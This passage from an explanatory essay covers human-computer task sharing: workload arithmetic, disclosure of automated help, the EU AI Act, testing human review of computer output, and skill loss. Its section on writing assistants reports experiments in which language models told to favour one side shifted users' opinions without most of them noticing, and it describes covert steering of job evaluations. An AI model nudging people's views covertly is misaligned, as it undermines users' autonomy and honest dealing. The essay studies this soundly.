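The same help does much less when she is not busy. With 0.4 requests arriving a minute, she would have an average of 0.67 requests on hand without the computer and 0.43 with it, and would hardly notice the difference. This agrees with Ephrath and Young's experiments, which Bainbridge summarises. People did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but performance in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator was better with the autopilot. Bainbridge concluded that aiding is best used at higher workloads.

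The computer's help is more effective if it takes requests only when the controller is busy, rather than taking a random quarter of them. If it takes a new request only when she already has one in hand and one waiting, which is close to Chu and Rouse's rule for manual flying, it takes 26% of the requests. That is about the same share as before, but she has an average of 0.85 requests in hand or waiting, compared with 1.5 under the random quarter. If the computer waits until three requests are queuing behind the one in hand, it takes only 12% and leaves her with an average of about 1.6. This is nearly the same load as with the random quarter, but the computer does only about half as much, and she stays in practice by handling 88% of the requests instead of 75%.

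### When checking cancels the gain

So far the controller has ignored what the computer does with its share. If she remains responsible for it, she has to check. Suppose again that the computer takes a random quarter, which is 0.2 requests a minute. Each minute she spends checking one of them adds 0.2 to the share of her time that is taken up. The formula then gives approximate results:

| Time to check each request | Share of her time taken up | Average number with her |
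|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1.5 |
| 15 seconds | 65% | 1.9 |
| 30 seconds | 70% | 2.3 |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 3.0 |
| 60 seconds | 80% | 4.0 |
| 75 seconds | 85% | 5.7 |

The gain disappears if checking takes a minute, because she might as well do the work herself. If checking takes longer, she is worse off than without the computer, and at two minutes the queue would grow without limit.

Checking can take more than a minute when someone works out her own answer to every request and then compares it with the computer's. If her own answer takes a minute and the comparison takes 15 seconds, she is in the last row of the table. The operators in Ephrath's study had the same problem.

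Correcting the computer also takes time. If she has to redo one in five of its requests, that adds an average of 12 seconds to each, so she saves no time once a check takes 48 seconds. To relieve a busy person, a designer should therefore look for tasks that are quick to check, or whose mistakes do so little harm that nobody needs to check them at the time. A task that is slow to do but quick to check, such as finding a free route through crowded airspace, is a better choice than a radio frequency change that she could do in seconds.

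If the computer takes requests only when she is busy, its work also needs checking then, unless the checks can wait until she is less busy.

Some assistants create other kinds of work. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) presents a program that tells a person supervising several search-and-rescue drones what to do next, but also generates extra tasks. The operators liked it and believed they could manage 7.54 drones with its help, compared with 6.83 without it. Their opinion matters because people don't use help they dislike. But operators estimating their own capacity may easily overlook the time they spend on the assistant, so only a test with seven or eight drones could confirm their estimate.

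### Starting and stopping at different points

Help that starts and stops at the same threshold can switch on and off too often. Suppose the computer takes a quarter of new requests only when the controller has three or more. If she has three and finishes one, the help stops, and the next arrival may start it again. In the example above, the help would start about eight times an hour.

If the help instead started when she had four requests and continued until she had only one, it would start fewer than three times an hour. The average number of requests with her would be about 2.1 under either rule, so she would lose practically nothing from the steadier arrangement. Small random changes caused most of the switching, and they are often too small to cross the gap between the two thresholds.

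She benefits because at every switch she has to notice that the division of work has changed, since she must know which requests the computer has taken. If Ephrath and Young were right, she also needs time to move between monitoring and controlling.

Another reason physiological triggers need a gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping help is that the help, if it works, lowers the workload that triggered it. With a single threshold, the computer would then withdraw the help, the workload would rise, and the cycle would begin again. Noise in the signal could cause more switching even when the workload was steady.

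The Communications Scheduler started holding back messages as soon as the soldier's workload was high, but it stopped only when his workload had fallen, he had read every held message, and he had pressed a button to confirm this. Dorneich and colleagues wanted to keep the Scheduler from repeatedly switching on and off, and to prevent a soldier from hearing a message on the radio while the earlier messages that explained it were still unread on his screen.

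The outdoor test exposed a drawback of this rule. The volunteers did not read the held-back messages during busy trials, and the Scheduler would keep diverting new ones until they did. A wide gap between starting and stopping makes help steadier, but it also prolongs any harm the help does.

### People who refuse help when they need it most

The queue calculation assumes that the controller lets the computer keep the requests it takes, but H. W. Sinaiko reported in 1972 that people may not. In the work he described, a computer could assign tasks and operators could overrule it. The operators seemed willing to let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light, but when loads were heavy they "much more often stepped in [and] over-rode the computer".

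By the arithmetic, the operators accepted help when it was least useful and rejected it when it was most useful. An operator who overrides a request has to do the work herself after spending time looking at the computer's answer, so overriding many requests puts her somewhere near the bottom of the table above.

Heavy loads probably also brought harder situations, and the operators could have been right to think that the computer would handle these badly. Or they may have felt that a serious situation called for their personal attention, however well the computer had performed. Bainbridge used the finding to show how much depends on what people believe about the computer's abilities. A designer can separate the two explanations by checking whether the overrides improved the result. If they did, the computer needs improving before anyone persuades operators to trust it. If they did not, practice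 with the computer under heavy loads might help, since operators who have only seen it work under light loads have no basis for relying on it when the load is high.

Whether help frees people to think depends on the kind of problem they face. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather or other abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported more planning in emergencies involving the aircraft itself, perhaps because not having to fly by hand let them think about the fault. Someone choosing which of a pilot's tasks to take over might therefore leave the pilot the part that most needs thought.

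People also recover more slowly from automation failures when the computer has been doing more of the work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had people do a simulated air traffic control task with automation that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between two aircraft. Participants whose automation did less of the work were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. If the computer takes over when the controller is busiest, its failures will come when she is busiest, and she will already be slow to respond to them.

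One answer is to give work back to people before they lose track of it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system, tested with 14 people, that estimates a controller's vigilance from EEG and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation to match. This is the opposite of relieving an overloaded controller, but a single system could need to do both in one shift, with one threshold for too much work and another for too little.

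### Results outside simulators

Most of the evidence on adaptive help comes from simulators. The Navy officers, the student controllers in Toulouse and the people in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment all worked with simulated aircraft, and the helicopter pilots wore virtual-reality headsets. According to Vogl, researchers have used EEG to distinguish levels of workload during real flights. This shows that a sensor can work in an aircraft, but not that changing the pilot's tasks in response would help. Vogl considers the move from estimating a person's state to validated interventions in real operations still incomplete.

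The Communications Scheduler went further, because its sensors changed what people heard as they walked outdoors. But the messages were recordings, civilians played the platoon leaders, and no lives depended on the low-priority messages they ignored.

Dorneich and colleagues' earlier work suggests that the setting can greatly affect how easily people are overloaded. In a simulated environment, at least 30 characters had to be shooting at a participant before his other tasks suffered. When real soldiers moved through a semi-urban area firing soap bullets at each other, fewer than three simultaneous tasks were often enough to overload them. Characters and tasks are different units, so the two numbers cannot be compared directly, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a threshold that suits people in a simulator could start the help far too late in the field.

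## Telling the person what the computer is doing

Bainbridge repeats Enstrom and Rouse's rule that a person must know which tasks the computer is dealing with and how. The rule is easy to break when the division of work changes from minute to minute.

Suppose the computer takes a new request only when an air traffic controller already has two. When an aircraft asks to descend, the controller thinks she still has two requests open, so she leaves this one to the computer. But the computer counted one of hers as finished a second earlier, so it has left the descent to her. Nobody answers the pilot, and the controller's screen looks the same as it would if the computer were working on the request. She can also make the opposite mistake and answer a request that the computer has already taken, perhaps with a different altitude from the one it gives.

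Small misunderstandings about which requests the computer is handling add up. If 48 requests arrive each hour, the computer takes 12, and the person is wrong about one in twenty, nearly two requests an hour will go unanswered and about one every hundred minutes will get two answers. Two pilots in a cockpit avoid this problem by saying aloud who is flying.

Under the rule, the controller also needs to know how the computer is doing its task. She may know that it is separating two aircraft and assume that it will change the altitude of one of them. If it turns that aircraft instead, she may already have sent a third aircraft into its path.

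### Four things to know about the help

A person may or may not know that assistance exists, that it is acting now, what it has changed, and why. Suppose a hospital's software lowers any heparin order above a maximum:

| What the doctor knows | Example | When she needs it | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the help exists | The software can lower a high dose | Before, along with what triggers it and how to stop it | Training time, but none during the work |
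| That it is acting now | A sign beside the dose shows that the limit applies | During | A glance, if the sign is always in the same place |
| What it changed | She ordered 1,800 units an hour and the pump is giving 1,500 | During, if she can still act on it, and afterwards in the record | A few seconds for each change |
| Why | The limit is 20 units per kilogram and the recorded weight is 75 kg | During, if she has to decide whether to override, and afterwards for anyone reviewing the case | Longest, because she has to check the reason |

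Each kind of knowledge depends on the ones above it. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so a light showing that it was active would have meant little. The reason takes the most effort to absorb, but it lets the doctor catch the software's mistakes. If the patient really weighs 100 kg, the doctor can see at once that the limit is wrong.

The more often the computer acts, the less a designer can show about each action as it happens. If the controller spends five seconds reading a notice for each of the computer's 12 requests an hour, she loses one minute an hour, which seems acceptable. A program that steadies a mouse pointer may make dozens of adjustments a second, so it can show only that it is on. The designer could add a signal for unusual cases, such as a correction much larger than normal.

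A log takes none of the person's attention while they are working, but it only helps if somebody reads it. The doctor is more likely to notice the delivered dose if it is shown beside her own order than if it is recorded in a separate file.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

A computer can show people what it has done more easily than what it has inferred about them. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the US Army's assistant for helicopter crews, had to show crews both. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how the assistant chose the page on each cockpit screen, the symbols on it, the position of pop-up windows and the area of the map according to the crew's current tasks. For instance, when the crew met an unexpected enemy, it could replace the route markings on the map with threats.

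The aircraft's sensors could not detect some threats, such as small-arms fire, so the associate also compared the pilots' actions with the mission plan. If the pilots swerved and turned their weapons, it could infer that they had met an enemy and rearrange the screens.

When such an inference was wrong, the screens would change for no reason the pilots could see. Each pilot therefore had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of the main instrument panel. The buttons showed, in a few words, the associate's current estimate of the mission phase and of each pilot's most important task, along with the associate's own most important task. A pilot could press the buttons to replace a wrong estimate with the right one. Earlier associate systems had given pilots no such direct way to see and correct the estimate.

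In early 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the associate in a Boeing simulator. They flew some missions with it and others with the same advanced equipment but no associate. On a scale where 4 meant "of considerable use" and 5 "extremely useful", they gave the mission button an average of 4.4, the pilot and copilot buttons 4.3 each, and the button for the associate's own task 4.0. They thought the associate recognised contact with an enemy fairly reliably, although it sometimes reacted when they meant to fly past.

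The pilots also reported a lower workload with the associate, scoring 46 points on a standard questionnaire compared with 57 without it. They could switch off any of its screen changes, but all eight left them all on during the full missions. Miller suggests that the buttons, and the associate's predictable behaviour, may have made them more willing to tolerate its mistakes.

That is plausible, but no crew flew with the associate and without the buttons, so we cannot tell from the ratings what the buttons contributed. The associate in the simulator also recognised only one change of intent, the reaction to an enemy, and did not yet divide tasks between the crew and the computer, so the confusion that Enstrom and Rouse warned about could hardly arise. The pilots were endorsing an easy way to see why their screens had changed. They had an average of nearly 25 hours of training, and some still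 complained of too little practice with the buttons.

### Help with pointing, and the feeling of being in control

Some help is so slight that a person may feel she did everything herself. *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) tested how much a computer could help before that feeling weakened.

Twenty-four people moved a mouse pointer from the middle of a screen to a target on the left or right. A program pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with mild, medium or high force, or not at all. At the mild and medium settings it helped only while the person was moving the mouse, but at the high setting the pointer travelled to the target even if the person stopped.

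Asking people whether they feel in control may prompt them to think about it, so the researchers used an indirect measure. When someone does something deliberately, the gap between the action and its result usually seems shorter than it is. Here, a beep followed each hit after a short delay, which participants estimated. A lower estimate suggested a stronger sense of having caused the beep.

| Help | Average error in estimating the delay |
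|---|---|
| None | −17 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16 milliseconds |
| Medium | +10 milliseconds |
| High | +5 milliseconds |

People kept their sense of control with mild help, but it dropped at the medium setting. It did not differ significantly between the medium and high settings. The averages are small and individual results varied by 70 milliseconds or more, so the exact level of help at which the sense of control drops is uncertain.

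Many people in pilot studies had been unaware of the different levels, but comments from the 24 participants indicated that they noticed even the mild help. They still felt that they had hit the target themselves, so a designer may not need to hide help to preserve the sense of control, at least for a task this simple.

Feeling in control is also a poor guide to how much the program helped. Someone who feels fully in control while getting mild help may credit herself with accuracy that came partly from the program, and be disappointed when she uses a computer without that help.

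### Writing assistants that shift opinions

When a computer helps someone move a mouse pointer, she at least knows where she wanted it to go, but an assistant that helps her write an argument can affect what she wants to say.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

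Compared with unaided writers, those whose assistant was biased towards social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was biased against it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small for an individual but could matter if millions of people used the same assistant.

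Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. Writers accepted whole sentences from the assistant only 11.5% of the time, and those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards the side its suggestions supported.

All of these writers knew that they had an assistant and could see its grey text whenever it appeared, so a notice that AI was helping would have given them no new information. Most of them did not notice that its suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed, and only 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought that it had affected their argument.

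The experiment had two weaknesses. The researchers made the assistant strongly one-sided to find out what was possible, so an ordinary product may have much less effect. They also did not ask for people's opinions before the writing task, for fear of committing them to an answer.

A larger study from the same group, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. People wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Those with a biased assistant moved almost half a point towards its position on a five-point scale, according to Science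 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

People who accepted none of the suggested text shifted their views too. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It found that people using an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluated and elaborated on the assistant's. Someone who rejects a sentence about wrongful executions has still spent a few seconds thinking about them. An office that counted only accepted suggestions would therefore underestimate how much the assistant influenced its staff.

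Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people, some before writing and some afterwards, that the assistant was or had been biased. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying of the warnings that "nothing helped". *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion that adapts to hidden measurements of a person's body, similarly notes that in earlier research, disclosing AI involvement tended to change how people rated content more readily than what they chose or shared.

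According to the press accounts, the warnings were general and did not identify which sentences were slanted or what the assistant had left out. A more specific warning might work better, but writing one requires knowing the slant, and even a model's developers may not know it.

Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI, much like a doctor giving her diagnosis before she sees the computer's. These notes give a writer something to compare with the finished text, even if they don't make the AI's suggestions less persuasive.

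Another approach is to show people afterwards what the computer contributed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) presents a tool that does this for work with language models. Several users were surprised by how much the model had decided without being explicitly asked, and one agreed with the results but realised they had not made the small decisions behind them. These comments from a handful of people show that the tool can make users more aware of what the model decided, but not that it changes what they do next.

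### Should help ever go unmentioned?

Reading a notice takes attention whether or not the help was right. The volunteers who tested the Communications Scheduler did better at their main tasks when it interrupted them less. An F-16 pilot has no time to read an explanation before Auto GCAS pulls up. If a spelling corrector asked the writer to acknowledge every correction, using it would be slower than retyping the words. Many kinds of help would no longer be useful if people had to approve, or even read about, every small adjustment.

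These are good arguments for unobtrusive help, but unobtrusive help can still be disclosed. The pilot learns about Auto GCAS in training, and the writer can see that the spelling corrector is on.

The heparin limit shows what can happen when nobody tells the doctor about it. She orders 1,800 units an hour and the software gives 1,500. The next blood test shows too little effect, so she raises the order to 2,000, but the patient still gets 1,500. She concludes that this patient responds poorly to heparin. The patient then moves to a ward whose pumps have no limit, and the new doctor continues the order for 2,000. The dose has risen by a third although nobody decided to raise it, and both doctors acted sensibly on what they knew.

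Someone who favours quiet help could reply that this requires only a screen that shows the delivered dose, without a pop-up, and that seems right. But disclosure in a manual or an evening log is not always enough, because the doctor needs to know the true dose when she decides what to order next.

Taking over from a computer is even harder if its help has changed how the person judges. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified medical-looking images with advice from a biased AI, and they kept making the same kind of error after the advice stopped. Switching off a biased aid may therefore not restore its user's earlier judgment.

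Undisclosed corrections also distort credit and blame. Suppose a doctor writes ten wrong orders in 1,000 and the software silently corrects eight. She and her manager know of only two, so she has no reason to change her habits. If the software fails for a month, she'll appear to have become five times as careless. If the software lowers a correct dose, the record may show her order but not the change that harmed the patient.

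Opponents of disclosure can point out that it also has social drawbacks. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. The control group relied on the AI 30.5% of the time. Workers who knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on it did so about 14% less often than the control group. The paper's model predicts that people who avoid good advice to protect their image will also make more mistakes. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less and seemed less competent to others.

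Disclosure does not always bring this penalty. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found that a label disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how code reviewers rated the programmer's competence, even though the study was large enough to detect the penalty earlier researchers found. As its title suggests, the penalty may fade where using AI is normal.

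Telling other people about the computer's help also has drawbacks, but that is a separate decision from telling the person who gets the help. A hospital could show a doctor every correction to her orders and give her manager only the figures for the whole ward. Investigators would still need the full record after an accident.

The hardest case is help that might work only because the person doesn't think about it. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid, and liked?* describes an experiment in which 672 people used an AI assistant to write evaluations of job candidates. The assistant changed the words they used rather than telling them to be fair. When it suggested stereotypically male traits for a candidate named Jennifer, evaluators rated her more competent, chose her as leader more often and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her.

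A supporter could say that Jennifer got a fairer evaluation, and that bias training has had poor or mixed results. An opponent could answer that the evaluators signed judgements that someone else had steered, and that a company could use the same method against Jennifer, who would be unlikely to find out.

The failed warnings slightly weaken the cases for both secrecy and disclosure. If people shift their views even after a warning, an employer who wants fairer evaluations has less reason to keep the assistant's purpose secret, since disclosing it may not spoil the effect. But for the same reason, an employer who has disclosed the purpose cannot claim that staff were free to resist the assistant's influence. Disclosure lets people object, refuse to use the assistant or ask who chose its suggestions, but the suggestions can still do harm, so someone also has to check which way they lean.

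### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

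These conditions are hard to meet. A writing assistant that shifts people's survey answers by half a point would probably not meet the requirement of significant harm, but a prescribing assistant might if its owner had secretly tilted it towards a more dangerous drug.

Article 50 deals with disclosure and has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* adds that no notice is necessary if this is obvious from the circumstances and context.

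Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input.

The European Commission (2026) approved draft guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and will formally adopt them once all the translations are ready. The guidelines are not legally binding.

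Article 50's notice concerns only whether a person is dealing with an AI. The article does not require software that assists people at work to show when it is acting, what it has changed or why. The writers in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment already knew they had an assistant, and a hidden mark in their text would not have revealed the assistant's slant.

Article 50 may not apply to the heparin limit. A fixed rule that people wrote may not count as AI under the Act, and software between the doctor's screen and the pump may not interact with her directly. Product safety rules and the hospital's own policies would then have to ensure that she sees the delivered dose.

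Adaptive aiding that uses sensors may fall under the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition. Article 5 prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Where emotion recognition is lawful, Article 50 generally requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it. The Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, but they do not mention mental workload. A company that wants to rearrange a controller's screen according to her brain activity would therefore need legal advice on which rules apply. Any notice the law requires may also be incomplete. *Sensed but Not Told* points out that telling people about the sensing may not reveal when or how the system adapted a particular response.

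Another provision, Article 26, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. Like the oversight duties, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Workers would learn that the system exists, but an employer could comply without telling them which of their decisions it had changed.

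## Testing whether the arrangement works

Telling people what a computer does for them doesn't show whether they decide better with it. To find that out, someone has to compare their decisions with the right answers. If the rent office wanted to test its caseworkers and its computer, it could proceed in this order:

1. Measure the caseworkers alone, the computer alone, and the two together, on the same cases.
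2. Insert known errors into the computer's output and count how many the caseworkers catch.
3. Check whether each override was right.
4. Switch the computer off and measure the caseworkers alone again.
5. Repeat the test some months later.

The office should take the first unaided measurement before the computer arrives, while it still has caseworkers who have never used it.

Caseworkers may remember a claim they have seen before, so the test has to compare the arrangements on the same claims without showing any caseworker a claim twice. The office could choose 200 old claims, establish the right answers, and split the claims into two sets. Half of the caseworkers decide the first set alone and later decide the second set with the computer's help. The other half decide the second set alone and later decide the first with the computer's help. The computer also decides all 200 by itself. Each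 arrangement then covers both sets, so an easier set can't favour one over another. The caseworkers need the same time limits as at work, and the claims have to be new to the computer, since a system can score well on cases its developers used to build it.

The inserted errors should copy mistakes that the computer has made, such as fetching the payroll record of someone with the same name. Reviewers would catch cruder mistakes more easily, so the office would overestimate how many real errors they catch. Bainbridge objected to raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, and the same objection applies to errors inserted during normal work. The office can reduce this problem by inserting few errors and telling staff that it inserts them, though the test takes longer with fewer errors. Before the letter goes out, a second person must remove any inserted error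 that the reviewer missed.

Whoever scores the overrides should not know which answer came from the computer and which from the caseworker. They also need to check a sample of the outputs that nobody overrode, because the errors caseworkers missed are among them.

### Thirty overrides in 1,000 outputs

Suppose the office inserts errors into 40 of 1,000 outputs and the other 960 are correct. The reviewers override 30:

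| | Overridden | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Correct outputs | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The reviewers correct ten errors and spoil 20 correct outputs, so the number of errors rises from 40 to 50.

The reviewers overrode 3% of the outputs, and two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. A manager who saw only the number of overrides would probably have been pleased. Since 4% of the outputs were wrong, the reviewers would appear to have caught three-quarters of the errors. The override rate would also suggest that they were paying attention but still trusted the computer.

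The detection rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. Because there were only 40 errors to find, the 95% interval is wide, from about 14% to 40%, but even at the top of that range the reviewers miss most of the errors. The office would need nearly 300 inserted errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side. The net effect is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anything from practically no change to about 20 extra errors.

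They spoiled only about 2% of the correct outputs. This outweighed their corrections because there were 24 correct outputs for every error, so the balance depends on how often the computer is wrong. If the reviewers kept the same two rates, the results for 1,000 outputs would be:

| Outputs with errors | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
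| 100 | 25 | 19 | 94 |

Review does more good than harm only if the computer is wrong more than about 8% of the time. An office that inserted errors into 10% of outputs to get a quicker result could conclude that its reviewers were useful, when they would do more harm than good at the computer's real error rate of 2%. It should measure the two rates separately and use the real error rate to recalculate the balance. This assumes that reviewers check just as carefully when errors are rare, which is unlikely.

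The two kinds of mistake may also differ in seriousness. If the reviewers corrected wrongful refusals and their own mistakes were small overpayments, ten corrections could easily outweigh 20 spoiled outputs. The office should also find out why the reviewers spoiled those outputs. If they had all misunderstood the same rule about overtime, a short lesson might remove most of the harm. Without the spoiled outputs, the review would have reduced the errors to 30.

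### Whether pairs beat the better of the two

Researchers have often compared people and computers in this way, though many did not test the computer alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments to compare human-AI pairs with people alone and AI alone. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

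On average, the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives further figures from this analysis. The pairs beat people working alone by 0.64. When the person was stronger than the AI, the pair beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54.

Pairing people with computers lowered performance on tasks that involved making a decision, but results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. This may be because a person who disagrees with the computer's diagnosis has to choose one answer or the other, while a writer can keep a good paragraph and replace a bad one.

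Most of the AI systems in that analysis were older classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis:

| Comparison | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
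|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means the average pair did better than about 70% of people working alone, if the scores follow a bell curve. The pairs still did worse than the better of the two working alone. This gap looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

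Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis measured how the AI performed alone. In the other 91%, the researchers could test whether people did better with AI, but not whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance.

In the 2026 results, the AI alone beat people on decisions but did about as well as they did on creative tasks. People also gained most from the AI's help when making decisions. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since a person helped by the AI can still do worse than the AI alone.

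Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answers, although explanations have had mixed effects on automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in several ways.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, a small number for an analysis of this size. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and since peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

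Recent medical trials fit the average. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors and the AI together again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. These results somewhat weaken the case for having doctors judge first, although judging first might still protect them when the AI is wrong.

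*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested forecasts about new ventures whose outcomes were still unknown, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Combining the best human expert's forecasts with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. The researchers combined the forecasts afterwards, so they did not test whether people and models would do better by discussing each venture.

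Stronger models have so far changed the average pattern less than one might expect. But they may make it more important to measure how the computer performs alone. As models improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks adding a person has tended to lower the score.

### How much of a decision is the person's own

Even if a person and a computer do well together, the person may have contributed nothing. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a measure of how much of an outcome comes from the person. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and something certain to happen has zero.

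If *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the computer's recommendation, then

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the computer recommended.

Suppose a computer recommends accepting half of all claims and rejecting the other half. If a reviewer always follows it, anyone who sees the recommendation can predict her decision, so her responsibility is 0%. If her decisions have no connection with the recommendations, seeing the recommendations doesn't help predict her decisions, and her responsibility is 100%. If she follows nine out of ten recommendations of each kind, seeing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty about her decision from one bit to about 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 47%. This is much higher than her 10% override rate because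 an observer cannot tell in advance which recommendations she will reject.

The measure does not show whether the reviewers' contribution was any good. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%. If half of the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example were refusals, and the reviewers overrode awards and refusals equally often, their responsibility would be about 19%, even though their overrides added ten errors.

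A low score can also be misleading. A caseworker who studies every claim and reaches the same conclusions as an accurate computer would score close to zero, just like one who signs without reading. An auditor would have to insert errors to tell them apart.

Douer and Meyer tried the measure on 60 students who played the part of quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short, intact items or mostly long, defective ones. A red or green square showed the computer's classification. The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by making the two groups overlap more. Every student used both a weak and a strong aid, with 50 practice decisions before the 50 that counted.

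The researchers then compared each group's measured responsibility with the amount that would have produced the best results:

| Student's own ability | Computer's ability | Best responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap was among weak students with a strong aid. They relied too much on their own judgement, and would have distinguished good items from bad ones better by looking only at the aid's coloured square. In a second experiment, with 30 students, the same combination gave almost the same result, 43%.

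The second experiment also tested an equally sensitive aid set for different priorities. It caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The best level of responsibility for weak students rose to 73%, and they took 85%. A person may therefore need to contribute a lot even when the computer is better at telling defective items from intact ones, if its designers set the alarm for a different purpose.

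After using each aid, the students answered questions about how much they had relied on it and how much it had helped. Douer and Meyer found a correlation of 0.94 between average felt responsibility and measured responsibility across the six groups. Students with a strong aid contributed less and felt that they had.

The weak students had a fairly accurate sense of how much they were contributing, but did not realise that it was too much. Their feelings also depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on their measured contribution. A correlation between six group averages is weak evidence about any one person. The students also learned after every decision whether they had been right. A caseworker seldom finds out, so her sense of her own contribution may be much less accurate.

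### Skill loss among colonoscopists

The first three steps of the test concern people who have the computer's help. Switching off the help shows how well they would do if the computer failed. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but it was on only some days.

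Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, went back to the records of 19 experienced endoscopists. They compared roughly three months before the AI arrived with three months afterwards, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place:

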